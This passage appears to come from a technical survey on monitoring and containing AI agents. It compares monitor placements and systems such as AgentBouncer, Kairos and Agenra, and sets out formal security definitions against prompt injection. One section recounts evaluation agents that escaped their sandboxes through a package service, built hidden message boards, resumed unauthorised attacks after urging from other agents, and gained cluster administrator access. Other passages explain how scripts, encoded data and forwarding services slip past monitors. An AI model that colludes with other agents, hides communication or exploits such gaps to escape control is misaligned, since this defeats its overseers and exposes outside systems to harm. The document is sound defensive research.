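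Once the script is running, it has to make requests to the operating system, called system calls, for almost everything it does outside its own memory. A monitor at this level receives a request to open the key file and another to connect to a numerical address. It can identify the exact file but not the reason for opening it, and encryption usually hides what the script sends. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a package and stealing data both appear at this level as a connection to some address.

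A proxy at the network exit can decrypt the upload and check its destination and contents, provided the agent's machine is set up to trust the proxy. It would not detect the script deleting the reports instead. A gateway receives requests in the service's own terms, such as "send this message to this person", so its rules can be precise. But the script can bypass the gateway and connect directly to the stranger's server unless something else prevents it.

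| Place | Visible to the monitor | Hidden from it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dispatch layer | Names and arguments of declared calls | What a tool or script does while it runs | Any tool that can run code |
| Gateway to services | Requests in the service's own terms | Work on local files | A direct connection |
| System calls | Files, programs and connections requested | Purpose, and the contents of encrypted traffic | A flaw in the operating system, or a program elsewhere that acts for the agent |
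| Network exit | Destination and, after decryption, contents | Damage inside the machine | A second connection, or an approved service that forwards requests |

Moving the monitor down towards the operating system improves coverage and widens the semantic gap. Three systems from 2026 handle this trade-off differently.

### AgentBouncer

AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries them out. Checking every call is difficult because there are so many. An ordinary coding task required 28,167 decisions on average. A fixed list of 60 permissions, such as permission to run standard system programs, settled 96.69% of them, and stored answers to earlier questions settled nearly all the rest. Only about eight per task went to a language model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter. They estimate that without the list and the stored answers, the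 arbiter would have needed 25.5 hours per task.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request itself. It judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request appears, the surer the arbiter must be that it is harmless. The system allows programs to make network connections only to their own machine or to a proxy, which decrypts web requests and sends them to the arbiter to be judged in the same way.

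One of the test attacks used a tool described as checking whether a code change was well formed. It did, but it also deleted a file of group passwords. Defences that examined only the agent's prompts and tool calls had nothing suspicious to find. Another defence recognised the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

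Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals and delivered each in four ways: through an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and code in the repository that ran during normal testing. This made 340 attacks, each paired with a real programming task. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the arbiter.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
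|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | System calls, against the fixed list | 0% | 8.2% |

Drift stopped most of the attacks that put a harmful command in the task but none of the attacks in the other three groups, which illustrates the script problem. AgentBouncer needs a model because fixed permissions, shown in the last row, stopped every attack but also blocked almost all of the agent's work.

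Most of the 36 successful attacks made requests that look harmless alone, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing with it, so the 10.6% success rate probably overstates the damage. A more serious weakness is that the arbiter can check which file a program is trying to change but not what the program will write. Attacks that added malicious code to a file that runs at start-up succeeded in 5 of 20 cases. The test also took its harmful goals from an existing collection rather than from someone trying to get past the arbiter. An attacker can reach the arbiter through the task description, and attacks that did so succeeded about twice as often as the others (14.1% against 7.1%).

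AgentBouncer's protection depends on the kernel, the installed system programs, the agent's software and the model provider. In unclear cases, it also depends on the arbiter's judgement and on that judgement staying valid. For example, if the arbiter lets a script run and someone then alters it, the stored permission still applies, although any new kind of request from the altered script gets its own check.

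### Kairos

Some actions can't be judged when they happen. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code repository. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever the developer saves a set of changes. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so a monitor that must decide immediately will either block ordinary work or let in an attack.

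Kairos can postpone the answer. It runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only connections to the outside are a shared folder, the network and a terminal. The monitor stands at these connections, so a tool call and a script arrive as the same file operations and web requests. For each effect e that follows a history of events h, it makes one of three decisions:

decision(h, e) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

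Kairos uses a written policy to decide the clear cases. It refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the data it carries is allowed to go to its destination. It defers everything else to an oracle, which can be a language model or a person. The oracle can release only deferred effects, so it cannot overturn a refusal.

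Kairos lets the agent keep working while an effect is on hold. It writes changed files to a private copy and holds back outgoing requests, giving the agent a stand-in reply. In the example, when the agent saves its changes, the hook exists only in the private copy. The hook runs and tries to send out the developer's key. The policy blocks this, and the attempt gives the oracle good reason to discard the hook. Kairos can't hold back a request whose answer the agent needs, such as a request to fetch a page, so the oracle must decide on those requests before they are sent.

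Hempel and colleagues separate what they can guarantee from what they can only measure. They guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile. They assume that the host computer, the isolation and the monitor can be trusted, that the model provider does not work with the attacker, and that the agent has no other connections. The guarantees do not cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine.

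Kairos is not guaranteed to release the right effects. It can't follow data through the model, so it compares outgoing text with incoming text. An agent that encoded the key before sending it would defeat this comparison, but the policy would still defer a request to an unfamiliar address.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with Kairos | Tasks completed without attacks, without → with Kairos |
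|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

In AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, so the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. Making Kairos refuse every deferred effect on AgentDojo left security about the same but reduced completed tasks from 85.1% to 42.7%. Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, largely because later steps needed effects that Kairos was holding.

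These results are weaker evidence about the boundary than they seem, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. There was no virtual machine to guard, and the researchers passed each named tool call to Kairos through an adapter. The policy could therefore use the tool's name and the role of each argument, which file operations and web requests would not provide. The researchers measured speed on the real boundary, at about two milliseconds per operation. The benchmark scores are good evidence for deferral and for the oracle, but they do not test the case that motivates the design, in which a script takes actions that do not appear in any tool call.

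### Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also works at the tool-dispatch layer, but addresses calls that may be acceptable once and harmful the second time. To catch these, the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

The main example is an agent that must send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. The text must come from a tool that removes the private fields, the address must come from a lookup in a designated directory, and the agent may send only one message. Agenra counts the message as sent before it calls the mail tool, and does not reverse this if the tool reports an error, since the message may have gone out anyway. The component that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code.

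When permissions can be used up, widening one can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent has a permission to delete file B once, followed by one to delete file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits each action. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

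Agenra checks whether a revision keeps every sequence of calls that worked before. The researchers wrote 51 revisions, 21 of which kept every sequence, and Agenra certified exactly those 21. The certificate does not show that a revision is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second send.

Only Agenra's core is machine-checked. The Python software around it must pass on exactly the call that the core approved, people must label the data correctly, and each tool must have only its declared effects. When the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Nobody can list in advance all the effects of a tool that runs arbitrary scripts, so Agenra suits agents with narrow tools. For other agents, it needs a monitor beneath it, closer to the operating system.

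The trials with live agents were small. Without protection, a Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks. With Agenra it never did, but a simple check that the researchers wrote by hand worked equally well. In a set of GitHub tasks, unprotected Claude models resisted every attack. A replay of the recorded calls showed that Agenra would have allowed five sends whose text came from the wrong tool. The core enforced the policy correctly, but the policy lacked the rule about the text's origin until the researchers added it.

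### Asking a person

Kairos and Agenra can both pass a decision to a person. People know things that no policy contains, such as whether they wanted this message to go to this colleague. But they are bad at judging 28,167 system calls or predicting what a script will do from its name. A useful prompt therefore describes a consequence and gives the actual recipient and contents. Deferral helps because someone who is asked about the hook after it has run can base the decision on its attempt to send a key.

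To prevent a gap between check and use, Agenra ties each approval to a single call with exact values. If the agent edits the summary after the reviewer approves it, the approval no longer applies. A used approval also can't authorise a second send.

Approval can also fail if the agent keeps acting while it waits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work. An action running in parallel could take effect before the person decided, so a rejection came too late to stop it. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model proposed such a parallel plan. In more natural customer-service tasks, the flaw had no effect because the models made their changes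 one at a time, although an injected instruction could trigger it.

Khan's fix is a gateway outside the framework that holds every action until someone decides whether to allow it. It blocked all the violations in the tests and took about a millisecond per action. Like any gateway, it can check only the actions that reach it. Khan used the operating system to force network traffic through it, but shared files and messages between programs on the same machine need separate restrictions.

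Frequent prompts create a different problem: if nearly every request is harmless, users get into the habit of agreeing, and the rare harmful request looks much like the rest. Khan raises two concerns from older research on people who supervise machines, automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes) and declining vigilance, but does not measure either. The tests of Kairos and AgentBouncer used models as judges. Agenra's analysis of possible workflows assumed a reviewer who approves every proposed send, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would decide correctly. None of this work shows how often a tired user would catch an attack.

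Results from Kairos and AgentBouncer give an idea of how often the user would have to answer. On AgentDojo without attacks, Kairos's policy released 83% of effects by itself, leaving about one in six for the oracle. If a person took the arbiter's place in AgentBouncer, they would have to answer about eight questions per coding task. That might be tolerable for one task a day but not for fifty. Fixed rules for the clear cases therefore help make approval workable, as well as saving time.

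### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested mediation against persistent agents that had time to look for indirect routes. OpenAI describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had left off several safeguards that its public products use. Each agent worked in a sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with agents in other runs. The agents could install software through a shared package service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet to download packages.

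The agents found ways to make the service send other requests on their behalf, and they also used it to leave one another messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their evaluation, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve. No outside attacker directed them, and nobody had planted instructions for them to find. But they did influence each other. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent's message told it to. An integrity policy would have treated such a message as untrusted data.

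OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to reach the internet directly on July 9. The outbound controls refused the request, and the agent then went through the package service instead. Agents were allowed to contact the service, and the service was allowed to contact the internet. By Denning's rule, those two permissions together allowed agents to send information to the internet, which OpenAI had meant to forbid. The service was another example of Hardy's confused deputy, so a monitor at the network exit would have received a request from an approved program, with no sign of which agent had caused it.

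People had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led responders to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and removed the password that the agents had shared. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had internet access and a message board again.

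### Did containment fail, or was it incomplete?

Software may not contain capable models for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. There is plenty of evidence for this view. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws, recovered from OpenAI's repairs within days, and took control of the virtual machine beneath at least two sandboxes. On July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

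*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the same events as a failure to apply known principles. It attributes the forwarded requests to incomplete mediation and the message boards to a failure of information flow. On this view, the incident revealed gaps in OpenAI's containment but did not show that containment is impossible.

The second reading fits the message boards well. The agents built the first board using credentials OpenAI had issued to them, without exploiting any flaw. The main board in July needed only permission to install packages, and as Wijk and colleagues note, the service was not designed to keep its users apart. A separate store for each run, or one that agents could read but not write, would have prevented agents from communicating this way, however capable they were.

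Incomplete mediation explains the internet access less well, because controls existed and the agents broke the software that was supposed to apply them. The isolation depended on the package service, which made that service part of the trusted computing base. A large general-purpose program cannot meet Anderson's condition that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Anyone can also describe any escape as incomplete mediation afterwards, so the diagnosis is useful only if it helps someone find the missing check beforehand. A list of everything the agents could reach, and everything those services could reach in turn, might have revealed the missing check, but OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox.

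The model's own behaviour still matters under either reading. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in some comparisons when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it reached this conclusion in hindsight.

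The position paper argues that repairs to system controls build on each other, because narrowing a correctly enforced policy keeps everything it already forbade, whereas retraining a model gives no such assurance. OpenAI now aims for a design in which breaking one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet, and its technical report calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Independence is hard to achieve, and although the sandboxes in this incident were separate, they all relied on the same package service.

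## What can be proved about an agent's security?

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover everything an attacker might send, but it requires a precise definition of security for an agent. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and some ordinary agents are secure under one but not another.

### Why noninterference is too strict

Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the times its user is free. The user wants it to answer anyone, including strangers. Noninterference requires that nothing a stranger receives depend on the user's private data. The reply depends on the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as the user intends.

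Costa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how a monitor would enforce the property. Once an agent had called any tool that might read private data, the monitor would have to forbid almost every call whose effects outsiders can see. For example, a mail assistant could not send mail after reading the mailbox.

Declassification allows exceptions, so a policy could permit the assistant to release the user's free times. But someone has to write a release policy for each task, and an agent may get a new task with every request. The policy also defines only what the agent may release, so it doesn't separate what the task would reveal without a prompt injection from what the injection adds.

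It is also too strict to call an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction. If a stranger's email instructs the calendar assistant to send the user's free times and the assistant obeys, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### What Fides guarantees

Fides, Microsoft's system for labelling an agent's data, provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, along with safety properties. A safety property rules out a bad event in every run, such as a payment the model chose after reading untrusted text. The monitor enforces the property by checking each call before it runs.

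Explicit secrecy concerns private data. Let d be everything the agent's tools can read and write, and let g be the combined effect on d of one particular sequence of tool calls. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if the public parts of d₁ and d₂ are the same, so that an outsider can't tell them apart. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence of calls the agent might make,

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This means that changing the private data changes nothing an outsider can see, as long as the agent makes the same calls. The definition doesn't cover what an outsider learns from which calls the agent makes.

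For example, suppose an agent sends a supplier a standard thank-you note only if the board has approved a contract. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy because sending the note has the same visible effect whatever the board's minutes contain, but the supplier still learns the decision from whether the note arrives.

An attacker can exploit this gap. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, and the agent sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both digits are public, so either message passes a check on the labels of its contents. If the email makes the model base its answer on the notes, the stranger learns one bit about them. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but the calendar assistant violates it because its reply copies private data.

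### A theorem about every program

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger result that also covers choices. It defines a small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model have labels. Programs can question a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. The theorem guarantees that, in every program in the language, an input can influence a result only if the input's label may flow to the result's label.

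Models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of what an observer sees under two different secrets, and let p_μ and p_ν be the probabilities that the program never finishes, for example because a label check stopped it. Then the total variation distance between the distributions satisfies

TV(μ, ν) ≤ (p_μ + p_ν) / 2

If the program always finishes, the two distributions are identical and the observer learns nothing. If it fails to finish 4% of the time under one secret and 6% under the other, the distributions can differ by at most 5 percentage points. Such small leaks can add up. Garby and colleagues point out that in CaMeL, ordinary software outside the label tracking retries a blocked program, so an attacker can repeat a one-bit leak until it reveals a whole secret.

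The researchers checked the proofs in Lean, and the same Lean code runs the agent, so the theorem applies to the program they tested. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks on the new agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem doesn't rule out such attacks, because it guarantees only that the labels track influence correctly, and the programmer chooses the policy.

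The calendar assistant still needs an exception before it can reply to a stranger. The language makes each exception an explicit step that a reviewer can find. Raising the trust level of data can't weaken the secrecy guarantee. But a programmer has to decide which exceptions to allow.

### An agent that never obeys strangers

Dongol's relative security, published in November 2026, needs no release policy because it compares the agent with a reference agent. It applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor checks every call and every untrusted read. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted content only as data and never follows instructions in it.

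A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content but sees different results because the private data differ. The agent is relatively secure if

for every leak between private values s₁ and s₂ in the agent, the reference agent also has a leak between s₁ and s₂

The attacker may have to send the reference agent different content to get that leak. This is why the definition accepts the calendar assistant. An email that instructs the assistant to send the calendar reveals only what a genuine meeting request would reveal to the same stranger. If the agent's memory also holds a password-reset code, and an injection makes it add the code to its reply, the agent fails because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

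The definition can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's task is to let anyone guess a four-digit code and to reply only whether the guess is right, but an injection makes it send the code itself. For any two codes, some guess would distinguish them in the reference agent, so relative security allows the injected message. Yet the real agent reveals all four digits, far more than the one yes or no that the reference agent reveals per run. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this agent, because the content sent to the reference agent may depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secret.

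### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol borrows the term from processor design, where a fence stops a processor from running ahead of its program in ways that might leak data. The fence theorem guarantees relative security for every plan, under these conditions:

- The fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, at or before the first untrusted read.
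- No later trusted input gives those tools back.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. It can't run a longer program or change the agent's memory.
- The model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The timing can't depend on the private data or the monitor's answers, although the contents of an injected call may use anything in the agent's memory.
- The run eventually ends.
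- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing or the monitor's refusals. The proof compares only runs in which the same number of visible calls occurs between one untrusted read and the next.

Within these limits, the theorem doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. It holds even if the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when the model obeys them. It also satisfies the stricter version of relative security.

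The proof follows the agent and the reference agent side by side:

1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no attacker's text to obey, so both agents do the same things.
2. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws the tools in the same step. The model may obey an injected instruction at any later step.
3. If it does, it requests a tool that is no longer available. The monitor silently refuses, and nothing changes that the attacker can see. Meanwhile, the reference agent waits.
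4. When the real agent returns to its plan, the monitor treats both agents' requests identically.

If the monitor left the tools available for even one step after the model read untrusted data, the model could use that step to send out anything in memory. The monitor can't safely wait, because an injection adds a new instruction that the model may follow at any time after reading it. A processor's fence can go later, just before the instruction that would leak data, because that instruction is already in the program.

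If an agent runs indefinitely, its security also requires that the model can't go on obeying injected instructions forever. The monitor may restore the agent's tools only when it clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content. One of Dongol's examples breaks this rule by restoring the sending tool for each day's report while an earlier email is still in the context window, so the email can make the agent send out the new report.

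The fence also restricts legitimate work, because the plan loses the withdrawn tools too.

### Where to put the fence

Dongol compares three plans that contain the same steps in different orders: reading a stranger's email, reading a secret and withdrawing the sending tool.

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, fence | The secret and anything already in memory |
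| Middle fence | Email, fence, secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early fence | Fence, email, secret | Nothing |

With the middle fence, private data can leak even though the agent loses the tool before it reads the secret. The agent may have kept private data from an earlier session, and the injection can send that data before the fence takes effect. The early fence holds however the model responds to the email, as long as each injection is a single call.

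The order of steps matters for other limits too. Suppose a monitor allows one outgoing message per run. If the agent sends the user's message before reading the email, an injection in the email can't send anything. If the agent reads the email first, the injection can send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's message.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

The user's approval can let the agent send mail after it has read untrusted content. In Dongol's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets approval for a reply and sends it. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

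If the user approves the tool, the monitor allows the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent send the private data to the attacker after the approval but before the planned reply. That message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user meant to approve.

If the user approves the exact message, the monitor allows the injected message only if it is identical to the approved reply. There are two cases:

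| | Private data differ from the reply | Private data match the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected message | Refused | Allowed |
| Planned reply | Allowed | Refused, because the approval is used up |
| What the attacker receives | The approved reply | The approved reply, one step earlier |

The attacker receives the same text in both cases. If the attacker can't time the messages, this agent is relatively secure for any injection that tries to send mail, provided the model can't obey forever. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether the private data match the reply. This reveals little when the data could be almost anything, but it could reveal a lot if they are a yes or no.

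Dongol proved or disproved relative security for 25 small agents, using about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Claude models helped write the theorems and proofs. Each disproof also gives a concrete test, consisting of two possible secrets, one input from the attacker and the observation that distinguishes the secrets. Most of the agents isolate one mechanism, and many of the proofs of security cover only the attack in the example, though the fence theorem is much more general.

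### Unwanted actions without a leak

An agent that leaks no data can still pay a stranger or delete a file. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up paper, extends the comparison with a reference agent to actions. The record of a run lists, in order, the trusted inputs and the agent's effects, such as payments and messages. An agent has relative integrity if the reference agent could also produce every record that an attacker can cause, given the same trusted inputs but possibly different untrusted content.

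Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent obeys whatever the invoice contains:

| Invoice | Agent's actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Pays Bob | Accepted |
| Instructs the agent to pay Mallory instead | Pays Mallory | Accepted |
| Instructs the agent to pay Mallory as well | Makes two payments | Rejected |
| Instructs the agent to delete the email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | Rejected |

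Relative integrity allows the agent to accept the second invoice, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice simply named Mallory as the payee. Obeying the instruction therefore gives the attacker nothing new. For the same reason, relative integrity can't rule out paying the invoice with an attacker's account number. The weakness is in the plan, which should check the payee against trusted information.

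An agent can prevent leaks without guaranteeing integrity, and vice versa. Suppose an assistant answers every email with the user's calendar. If an injection makes it answer twice, the second message reveals nothing new but is an unwanted action. In Dongol's model, EchoLeak is the opposite case, a leak without a new kind of action. Copilot's answers could already contain images, so requesting one was not new, but the image's web address carried private data.

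An agent can pass both tests and still be vulnerable. Dongol describes a support desk that uses a model to check that an email contains the customer's credential before sending order details. An injection makes the model accept an email without the credential. Under the definition, this adds no new leak, because the reference agent already lets people test a guessed credential. The action isn't new either, because the reference agent sends the same reply to a customer who provides the right credential. But the injected email works for every customer, while an email with a credential works only for that credential's owner.

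Relative robustness closes this gap by requiring the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions. In recorded games of Tensor Trust, where players protect accounts with prompts, one 18-character input got past the defences of 43 accounts that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these accounts to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the support desk and still lets it serve customers.

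These are the results for several common defences, each tested on a small example agent:

| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve the exact call, ignoring timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow only one fixed web address | Yes | No | No |
| Use a quarantined model without labels | No | Yes | No |
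| Approve the tool | No | No | No |

The result for the fixed web address holds only for the injections in that example, but the fence theorem extends fully to integrity and robustness.

Narrower fixes can leave the agent more useful. In a model of one AgentDojo banking task, a bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. A fence blocks this payment but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Allowing payments only to known payees blocks the attacker and lets the agent pay the bill, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

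### What the proofs leave out

Relative security needs a fixed plan, because without one there is no reference agent to compare against. It therefore doesn't cover agents such as Codex, which choose each call after reading the result of the last one. The guarantees from Costa et al. and Garby et al. do cover such agents, but they require labels and policies that specify what the agent may release.

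The comparison also can't detect a faulty planner. If the plan sends the payroll to the wrong person, the reference agent does the same. Dongol also excludes side channels and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The query could give the attacker private data, and the attacker could read the query before choosing the answer.

Policies can be wrong too, and *Tether* (2026) describes a system that checks a policy before anyone uses it. Given a starting state and a description of a bad state, a language model tries either to prove in Lean that no sequence of actions the policy allows, however long, reaches the bad state, or to find a sequence that does. This can catch a mistake in a long policy, but only if someone has described the bad state.

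None of these security properties measures usefulness, so developers have to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, because it also stops the reference agent from doing anything. Removing a tool can even make an agent no longer relatively secure. Suppose the plan emails a report to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent send the same report in a web request. The agent is relatively secure while email is available. If the monitor removes only the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, so the web request becomes a new leak.

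Finally, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the agent, and the deployed software may differ from it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) explains that Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a real system. Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software, including complete mediation. Another is that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can observe, which is false if the chat window loads images from the web.

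A third assumption is that a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content. ChatGPT's saved memories broke this assumption in the SpAIware attack. In Dongol's model of that attack, the monitor withdraws image loading when the agent reads a web page, but not when the agent loads a saved memory, so the planted instruction still works. The theorem holds again if the monitor treats saved memories as untrusted content and applies the fence when the agent loads them.
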